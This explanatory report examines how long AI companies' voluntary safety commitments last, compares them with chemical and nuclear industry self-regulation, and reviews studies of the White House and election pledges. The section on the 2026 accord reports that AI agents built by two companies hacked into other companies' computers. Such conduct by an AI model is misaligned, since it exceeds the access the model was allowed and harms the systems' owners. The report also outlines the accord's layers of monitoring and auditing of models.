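# How long AI companies' voluntary safety commitments last, and what undermines them

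## What a voluntary commitment is and how it can fail

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes, without any law requiring it, to take or avoid a stated action. Since 2018, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made many such promises. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, keep them out of certain uses and, in a few cases, stop training or selling them if the safeguards are no longer adequate for the dangers. Most of these promises concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that about 30 governments helped to set up, notes that most efforts to manage the risks of such models remain voluntary, although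 a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

Self-regulation is a wider arrangement in which a company or an industry writes, applies and can change its own rules. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models once they are in use, describes AI self-regulation as a system in which the participating companies set the standards, and reputation, contracts and pressure between firms enforce them. It says this produces minimum standards that bind only the companies that sign. Promises and self-regulation usually occur together, but either can exist without the other. A company can make a promise to a government in wording the two negotiated, and it can follow strict internal rules that it has never promised anyone to keep.

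### Four kinds of promise

Some promises are joint pledges to a government. In July 2023 seven companies, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the White House eight commitments on the safety and security of their models. One was to carry out red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

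A company can also bind itself through a safety framework, a published document in which it states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The main commitment is usually an if-then commitment, under which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt if a model reaches a threshold, a level of capability or risk fixed in advance. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model at the "High" level needs specified safeguards and security controls, and at the "Critical" level OpenAI must stop further development until its protections meet a stricter standard.

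Limits on permitted uses govern what customers and the company's own product teams may do with a model, however capable it is. Google's 2018 promise not to design AI for weapons is the best-known example. Finally, some promises concern resources or corporate structure. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research into controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

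These promises are tested at different times, which affects how much evidence a good record provides. A limit on military use is tested whenever a defence ministry offers a contract. A promised share of computing power has to be provided every month. An if-then commitment may require almost nothing for years, until a model crosses the threshold, and then it may require the company to give up a product launch. A company that has kept such a promise for three years without reaching the threshold has so far given little evidence that it would keep the promise after reaching it.

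### Why companies promise and governments accept

Reputation is the easiest motive to satisfy. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that a firm can show its support for public goals by announcing a watermarking scheme, which uses hidden marks to identify AI-made images and text, often without disclosing technical details or letting anyone verify it. Recruitment is another motive, because researchers who worry about AI can choose where to work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies respond to public assessment particularly where their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Business customers have a more obvious interest in safety commitments, because a firm that builds its product on someone else's model may inherit the legal and operational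 risks.

A company may also make a promise to help prevent a law. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that industries sometimes regulate themselves to pre-empt government regulation. Promises can also shape later laws. European and Californian rules now refer to the companies' safety frameworks, so the firms that wrote the first frameworks supplied much of the vocabulary. These motives don't rule out sincere concern. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) sharply criticizes the companies' promises as a form of governance, but grants that the companies built more safety infrastructure than any law required and that several delayed or restricted releases after their own tests. Early on, a sincere company and a calculating one may behave the same way, and the difference may not show until keeping the promise conflicts with the company's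 interests, if it shows at all.

Governments have their own reasons for accepting promises instead of passing laws. Voluntary measures let companies try different methods, as Wang and colleagues point out, and can apply across countries whose legal systems would struggle to agree on a statute. When the evidence is uncertain, legislating early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. Officials have therefore often treated promises as temporary measures. The White House text committed the companies only until regulations on the same issues came into force. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) similarly argued that self-regulation could lay the groundwork for formal rules but would probably not be enough alone. When 16 developers signed further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs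 the safety report, welcomed the promises and said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (quoted in Tech Monitor, 2024).

The weakness of a voluntary measure is that it normally carries no penalty and often has no one monitoring it. A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would hurt the promiser more than keeping it. Suppose that keeping a promise costs a company $50 million in delayed sales, and that a breach, once exposed, would cost it $200 million in lost customers. If every breach came to light, the company would have good reason to keep its word. If only one in five did, the expected cost of a breach would fall to $40 million, less than the cost of keeping the promise, and the same promise would no longer be credible. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021),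 a mathematical model of companies racing to develop AI, likewise finds that pledges lead to socially beneficial outcomes when peers or an institution punish those who break them. The model assumes this punishment, which most of the real promises lacked.

### How a promise fails

The simplest failure is a breach, in which a company acts against a commitment it has not changed or withdrawn. Proving a breach takes evidence of what the company did, such as test records, contracts, internal messages or staff testimony, and an obligation clear enough to judge that conduct by. A clear obligation can be harder to find than the evidence. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relayed a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three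 of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute, the government body that does the testing, the access they had agreed to. Whether that was a breach depends on which models the companies had agreed to hand over, and by when.

In a reinterpretation, the company keeps the text of a commitment but reads it so that it no longer applies to the case at hand. For instance, the first White House text covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company slightly behind the leader could have argued that none of its models were covered. The September 2023 version removed that argument by comparing each signatory's new models with its own most advanced one. To detect a reinterpretation, an outsider has to compare the company's original explanation of the wording with the one it gives after the wording becomes inconvenient.

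A company can rewrite a commitment by changing or deleting the text, openly or silently, and dated copies provide the evidence. For *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with the companies' published explanations of their revisions. In its first framework, for example, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The second version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's own list of twelve changes does not mention the difference. Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced with altered text under the same web address or version label, so a reader with only the current copy could not notice the change. Two of the nine replacements changed the substance of a commitment.

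A commitment lapses when it falls out of use without anyone breaking or repealing it. The White House pledges could lapse this way because no office is in charge of them. No one has undone them, although the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which belonged to the same policy, is no longer in force. The evidence of a lapse is mostly that something is missing, such as a report that stops appearing or a team that the company does not replace, so it takes a long record to tell an abandoned practice from a delayed one.

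Outsiders often cannot tell whether a promise has failed. Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators and gave each of the 16 signatories a point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The average score was 53%. On the security of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent security might sensibly keep quiet about it, and most of the commitments did not oblige anyone to publish proof. The low scores are therefore strong evidence that the public cannot check this promise, but only weak evidence that companies broke it. After two years of scrutiny, Bengio and colleagues still list the extent to which companies meet their voluntary commitments among the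 gaps in the evidence.

### When a revision is a weakening

Stelling and colleagues warn against counting every rewritten promise as a broken one. A company may revise a commitment after learning that a threshold was badly drawn, and it may simplify its public document while tightening its internal practice, or do the reverse. But when they compared two frameworks across versions, they found changes that are hard to read as learning. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed to having outside testers probe its safeguards. By August the text said only that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. xAI gave no reasons, so outsiders can't rule out an innocent explanation, but the August text commits the company to less.

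Zhu's figures suggest that companies usually loosen commitments when they change them. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent document. That excludes 173 new commitments, and including them lowers the share to a little under half. Some frameworks got stronger on balance. In Google DeepMind's most recent revision, for example, only 6 of the 16 changes to existing text were weakenings. Zhu's count also gives a trivial edit to a reporting schedule the same weight as the removal of a promise to stop.

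A change can weaken a commitment even when the company announces it. Anthropic, for example, explained at length its 2026 decision to remove its promise to pause unilaterally. On Zhu's strict test, which asks whether the company's account would tell a reader that this commitment had changed and in which direction, 70% of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On a looser test that accepts a mention of the general topic, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies thus tend to mention the area in which they have weakened a commitment without saying that they weakened it. These figures come from a single author, and the changes were classified only by him and by Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker but much less well on whether the company had announced it, so the figures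 on announcements are less reliable than the classification of changes as weaker or stronger.

### What to ask of each promise

We can compare the cases by asking how specific the promise was, what the company had to give up to keep it, who could check that it was kept, who could change it, and what happened under pressure.

A commitment first needs to be specific, because its other qualities depend on that. The White House signatories committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to imagine what would clearly violate that. Even with detailed criteria, Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements, in large part because of the wording. How demanding a commitment is to keep also matters, because even an impressive promise is weak evidence of how a company will behave if the company will not have to keep it soon. Stelling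 and colleagues found that companies behind the frontier had the best provisions on 16 of their 65 criteria, and one explanation they offer is that these companies face less pressure to carry out what they write.

An outside audit can be narrower than it sounds. The version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored provided for roughly yearly outside reviews of whether the company had followed its procedures, but expressly not of whether the results were safe. The company that makes a promise can nearly always change it. Anthropic's board approved changes to its framework and consulted a separate trust about them, which is more than most developers describe. But Rost observes that when the company revised the document in May 2025, no external body could object or demand a justification.

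Pressure to weaken a commitment may come from a rival's release, a large customer, a government or investors. Some commitments include a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards, or excuses it from pausing, because of what rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 framework has one. A company that invokes such a clause technically keeps its promise, but the public gets less protection than the commitment's threshold seemed to offer.

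### Timeline

- **April 2018:** OpenAI's charter promises to help, and stop competing with, a safety-minded rival that is close to building human-level AI first.
- **June 2018:** Google promises not to design AI for weapons; it drops the promise in February 2025.
- **July 2023:** OpenAI promises a fifth of its secured computing power to safety research; it dissolves the team responsible in May 2024.
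- **July 2023:** Seven companies give the White House eight commitments; nine more sign by July 2024.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its first safety framework, with a pledge to pause; it removes the unilateral pledge in February 2026.
- **November 2023:** Four developers agree at Bletchley Park to government testing before release.
- **January 2024:** OpenAI deletes an explicit ban on military use from its usage policies.
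- **May 2024:** Sixteen developers promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- **April 2025:** OpenAI adds a competitor clause to its safety framework.
- **May 2025:** OpenAI abandons a plan to end its non-profit parent's control of the business.
- **January 2026:** A Californian law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks takes effect.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic refuses a US defence department demand to lift its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.
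- **2026:** AI companies pause training runs and withhold models on safety grounds.

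## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear power industries

The American chemical and nuclear power industries each began regulating themselves after a disaster, and have done so for much longer than the AI companies. Chemical manufacturers set up Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. In its first decade Responsible Care did not make its members cut pollution any faster than other firms, and it may have slowed them down. INPO has a much better reputation, though its success is harder to prove.

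### What the chemical companies promised

The disaster at Union Carbide's Bhopal plant hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Favourable opinion of chemical companies in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990 (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000), and people who lived away from the plants did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together included more than 100 management practices.

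The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how large the reduction should be. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Enforcement was weak as well. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. At first, as Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice*, only a consultant saw individual companies' results, and members had no deadline for implementing the codes. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of slow companies to one of its committees, whose members and staff urged those companies to do more. Some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure, but the association said it had never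 expelled anyone. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because competitors who jointly punish another company may be breaking antitrust law.

### What happened to members' pollution

Some scholars expected Responsible Care to work without penalties, because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers and companies would learn from each other. Others expected companies to sign up and then do very little. King and Lenox could test this because American law has required larger factories since 1987 to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They assembled records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. About 130 of the firms took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the rest served as the comparison group. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared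 each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size and type.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox credited this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. But members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox estimate that after 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. One explanation they offer is that the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it.

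King and Lenox describe the evidence that members did worse as weak. When they used a method that in effect compares each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference in improvement relative to the rest of the sector was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left, so this method had little data to draw on. However, they found no evidence that members did better.

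Another difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If firms that found it hard to cut pollution joined to get help, their slow progress might reflect that difficulty rather than any effect of the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to isolate the programme's effect by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. In an earlier draft, they give the example of a company under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. The pressure might make the whole company more likely to join, but it would not by itself change emissions from the company's plant in Louisiana.

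A study of 3,278 plants, using data from 1988 to 2001, estimated that membership in the self-regulation programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of reductions. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. That assumption is debatable, although the study includes statistical checks on it. An earlier draft, with a somewhat smaller sample, found no reduction on average and an increase of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. We can therefore be fairly confident that the early programme did not reduce pollution, but much less confident about how much it increased pollution.

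In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants.

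A plausible explanation for why the programme reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion makes the news and damages every chemical company's reputation, while a slightly slower fall in routine emissions does neither. King and Lenox argue that the companies had joined forces to protect their shared reputation rather than clean air and water, and that a trade association can do this by changing what people think instead of fixing the problem. If so, members worked hardest on the commitments that protected their own reputation, and their record on accidents was a poor guide to how well they kept the others.

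### Which companies join

King and Lenox also looked at which companies joined. Members tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, as one would expect of companies with a lot to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But they also tended to operate in dirtier parts of the industry, and to pollute more than firms of similar size in the same line of business.

This is a form of adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the participants who make it less valuable to everyone else. A company with a poor record gains more than a clean one from a badge that makes all members look alike. If it later has an accident, it can also cite its membership as evidence that it was not negligent. More innocent explanations are that a dirty company has more to learn from the others and that, as King and Lenox acknowledge, members may have reported their emissions more carefully.

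In 2003 Lenox and Nash compared four trade associations' programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. According to the summary in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003), more polluting firms tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided this adverse selection had a history of expelling members who did not comply. Lenox presents expulsion only as a possible explanation, which seems right because four programmes can differ in many other ways.

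The association of chemical distributors, which store and deliver the manufacturers' products, did expel members. It expelled three in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside checker, and nine more after it introduced compulsory inspections in 1998. Nash traces this strictness to the manufacturers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors, so distributors faced a separate audit from each one and preferred a single audit that all of them would accept. A distributor that failed could lose business, a more direct penalty than embarrassment at a meeting.

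### What outside auditors changed

By the early 2000s, membership of Responsible Care had become a weak sign of good practice. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, note that laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. The association announced a redesign in 2002. From 2005 it required every member to be certified by independent auditors, with first audits due by the end of 2007 and renewal every three years. King believes his research with Lenox helped bring about the changes, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

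The auditors visit a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. They check whether it has a system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress towards them, but do not limit its emissions. Vidovic and colleagues compared members and non-members before and after certification began, using data from 1995 to 2010. In their preliminary results, members' emissions fell relative to those of other chemical plants after the change, so outside audits seem to have helped somewhat. However, members still polluted more than non-members, and their emissions did not start to decline faster.

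### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a similar valve fault occurred at a plant in Ohio, but no one passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 partly to make sure that plants learned from each other's faults. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's account of INPO's first years, takes its title from the executives' belief that another serious accident at any one plant could destroy the whole industry.

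About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant to watch the operators at work and examine maintenance and training. Some team members are on loan from other electricity companies and run reactors themselves. INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but it shows them to the chief executives at an annual meeting, where each can see how their company compares. Confidentiality encourages staff to speak openly to the inspectors, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the inspectors are too lenient. The industry's mutual insurer, which the electricity companies own, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums.

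INPO repeatedly criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but the owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its recovery plan was inadequate because it did not address failures by top management. The company's two most senior executives left early in 1988, and the plant restarted the following year.

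So private criticism from peers failed for years and succeeded only after a regulator had stopped the plant from operating. INPO still made a difference, because it pressed for a change of leadership as well as better behaviour in the control room. Rees, quoted by King and Lenox, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox add that INPO twice chose to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

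Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. No American power reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since, and emergency shutdowns have become much rarer. But all the companies joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note this problem for concentrated industries in general. The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979. There are good reasons to think INPO helped, but there is no estimate of its effect like those for Responsible Care.

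### Which of these conditions AI companies meet

AI companies resemble the nuclear industry most closely in that there are few of them. Sixteen developers signed the Seoul promises, and fewer build models at the frontier, whereas Responsible Care had well over a hundred members in a chemical industry of about 1,500 firms. A small group can meet in one room, and its members would notice if one stopped cooperating.

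AI companies can also be hurt by each other's accidents, but so could chemical companies, and that didn't make them cut pollution faster. Reactor owners have a stronger financial stake in each other's safety, because if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law makes the owners of all the other reactors help pay. AI developers have no such arrangement. A disaster at one of them could bring stricter laws for all, but it could also send that company's customers to its rivals.

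Competition is probably the largest difference between nuclear power and AI. When INPO began, most electricity companies had a regional monopoly and charged prices that state regulators approved, so they lost no customers by teaching another company how to run its reactors safely. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers. An engineer on loan from a rival would see what they most want to hide, and they can lose sales if they delay a product for safety reasons.

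AI companies also lack the backing INPO had from a regulator and an insurer. No American agency licenses frontier models the way the NRC licenses reactors, and the White House Accord of 2026, which provides for outside auditors, is voluntary. The developers have no mutual insurer that charges them more after a bad inspection.

It is also hard to measure whether self-regulation works. To show that Responsible Care was not working, King and Lenox needed the emissions reports that the law required from members and non-members alike, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI is currently one of them, because studies such as Wang and colleagues' have to rely on what the companies choose to disclose.

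Comparing these two programmes cannot show which conditions matter most, because INPO had nearly all of them and the early Responsible Care had few. A third group, the chemical distributors, competed with one another and had no regulator like the NRC to back their code, yet they accepted compulsory inspections and expelled members because the manufacturers they depended on wanted proof of compliance. Large business customers, or the cloud companies that supply computing power, could put similar pressure on AI developers, but this would not necessarily make AI safer. When Nash described the distributors' stricter system, no one had yet studied whether it improved their environmental performance.

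## Joint pledges to governments and the public

AI companies made eight joint commitments to the White House in 2023, signed an accord on protecting elections in 2024, and signed another accord with the White House in September 2026. Developers also made a set of promises in Seoul in May 2024, mainly that each would publish its own safety framework. None of these pledges carried a penalty, and most of what the public knows about whether the companies kept them comes from the companies.

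### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House voluntary commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. All accepted essentially the same list, though some train frontier models and others mainly sell software, chips or data services.

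*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) sets out the commitments under safety, security and trust. For safety, companies would test their models before major releases, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself. They would also share information about risks with governments and each other. For security, they would protect unreleased model weights from hackers and their own staff, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. For trust, the broadest group, they would label AI-generated images and audio, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study harms such as discrimination, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

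When the second group signed, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". But the Biden administration didn't assign any office to check compliance, and it didn't ask the companies to show what they had done, apart from the reports due with major new models. It said only that it would keep reminding them of their responsibilities.

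The first check came a year after the first signing, when the journalist Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less progress on sharing information, public reporting and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. She relied mostly on the companies' own brief answers.

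### How the signatories scored

Wang and colleagues' own study, in which the average score was 53%, uses stricter rules of evidence. The researchers scored each of the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators. They counted only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1.

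OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers | 35% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
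| Label AI-generated images and audio | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |

The 92% score for labelling is inflated because companies whose models produce no images or audio automatically received full marks. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Among the eight companies whose models produce images or audio, the average was 84%, still the highest for any commitment.

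The figure for model weights has a similar problem. The paper's abstract gives 17%, but its detailed scores give 23%, with ten companies at zero instead of eleven. The difference comes from Palantir, which received full marks in the detailed scores because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. Either way, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned points by disclosing anything about their security.

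Eight companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report problems. A zero here is stronger evidence that a company fell short than a zero for security, because a reward scheme that nobody has heard of will attract few reports. One of the eight, Salesforce, had a reward scheme but never said whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

Companies disclosed the most where it helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues observe the market rewards anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company scored for helping citizens understand AI.

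The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. The early group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. That seems likely, since six of the seven early signatories were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, lower than several companies that signed later.

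The date a company signed therefore probably matters less than what kind of company it is. The researchers also counted Forum membership itself as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators, which could account for about 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and non-members.

### Scoring access to model weights

The White House text says companies will limit "access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". A company scored the point only if its documents described controls on access to the weights themselves, not just rules protecting data or code.

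OpenAI passed because it had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic failed because its safety framework discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights. On another indicator, for programmes to detect insider threats, Anthropic passed because its framework mentioned one, while OpenAI failed because the researchers found no evidence of one.

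We can't tell from this whether more people could copy the weights at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic could have gained the point by publishing one more sentence, without changing its security. OpenAI would have kept its point even if it had stopped enforcing its access rules in 2024, as long as it left the description online.

Under the same standard of evidence, Salesforce did not get the point for testing. It reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but did not show that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Wang and colleagues were more generous elsewhere. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though they note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

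The companies' own claims of success are also weak evidence that they kept their commitments. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing information about its models' abilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Their reading is more natural, because another commitment already covers public reports, but the White House text doesn't define what sharing requires.

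The study measures what companies had disclosed on one date, 17 months after the first signing. It does not establish whether any company broke a commitment. It also cannot show that compliance decayed, which would take at least a second round of scoring by the same rules, or that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, since OpenAI might have done everything that earned its 83% score without signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a promise, signatories should publish a report on what they did to keep it. This would help separate new measures from old ones, although outsiders would still need a way to verify the report.

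### The 2024 election accord

In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord at a security conference in Munich, promising to counter AI-generated content that could deceive voters. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Under the accord's eight commitments, companies would develop tools to identify AI-generated content, assess their own models for election risks, and detect and respond to deceptive material on their platforms. They would also work with each other and with outside experts, educate the public, and be open about their policies and actions.

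A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what the signatories had reported. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, had praised the accord but wondered whether it was more than public relations. It looked at three opportunities companies had to describe their progress in 2024: a May letter from Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee; a September offer to publish updates on the accord's website; and a December letter from the Brennan Center to all 27 companies.

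The Brennan Center scored the companies leniently. It rated each commitment as met, partly met or unreported, took the companies at their word, and kept the best of a company's three ratings. It also excused companies from commitments that made no sense for them, so it did not expect the chip designer ARM, for instance, to have a policy on deceptive posts.

Even so, reporting was uneven. About 85% of the signatories gave Warner some information, but fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. On average, the companies that reported covered about two-thirds of the eight commitments. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times.

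The replies also differed in how specific they were. Google told Warner about its election information panels and a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X, the social media platform, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", but did not describe what the teams did. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry group that works on labelling content, but did not mention any specific contribution to it.

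Companies may have responded better to Warner because a senator can hold hearings and propose laws. But he also wrote six months before the American election, while the Brennan Center wrote after it, when the companies may have lost interest. We can't separate these explanations, but under either one, many companies did not keep reporting without pressure from a powerful official or an approaching election.

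Silence is more damaging under this accord than under the White House commitments, because the signatories had promised to be transparent with the public. But the accord did not specify how often they should report or in how much detail, so a company could publish its election policies, ignore every letter, and still claim to have kept its promise.

No one knows whether the accord protected any election. The Brennan Center says there is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of a major election, but the same might have been true without the accord. The 2024 campaigns still included automated phone calls that imitated candidates' voices and chatbots that gave voters false information.

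The Brennan Center recommends that signatories of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits, with a board of outside experts supervising the auditors. A common fund would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient auditor, or for an auditor to go easy on a client to keep its business.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That day Trump also ordered the government to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies' computers.

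*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a one-page voluntary accord that sets out four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that any problems get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

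The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text allows that governments might later write the measures into law. The 2023 text was more definite, stating that managing the risks "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement".

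The accord also covers fewer companies. Of its six signatories, only xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon were among the first to sign in 2023, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the 2026 meeting without signing. Palantir's leaders did the same.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* makes a reasonable case for the arrangement. AI companies do much of their own safety testing, and the accord adds a second opinion from outside. It also involves the board in safety, rather than leaving it to engineers and safety staff. The accord improves on the 2023 list because parts of it are easy to check. For example, it is easier to establish whether a company has hired an outside auditor than whether it has "empowered" its safety staff. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a starting point for standards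 across the industry.

The outside audit is also the part of the accord most open to criticism. Business Standard notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The auditor judges whether a company's controls work as intended, and without shared standards, this means as the company intended. A developer that reviews everything its agents do on the internet and one that reviews one action in a thousand could both pass, if each did what it had planned. Responsible Care's audits of management systems had a similar limitation.

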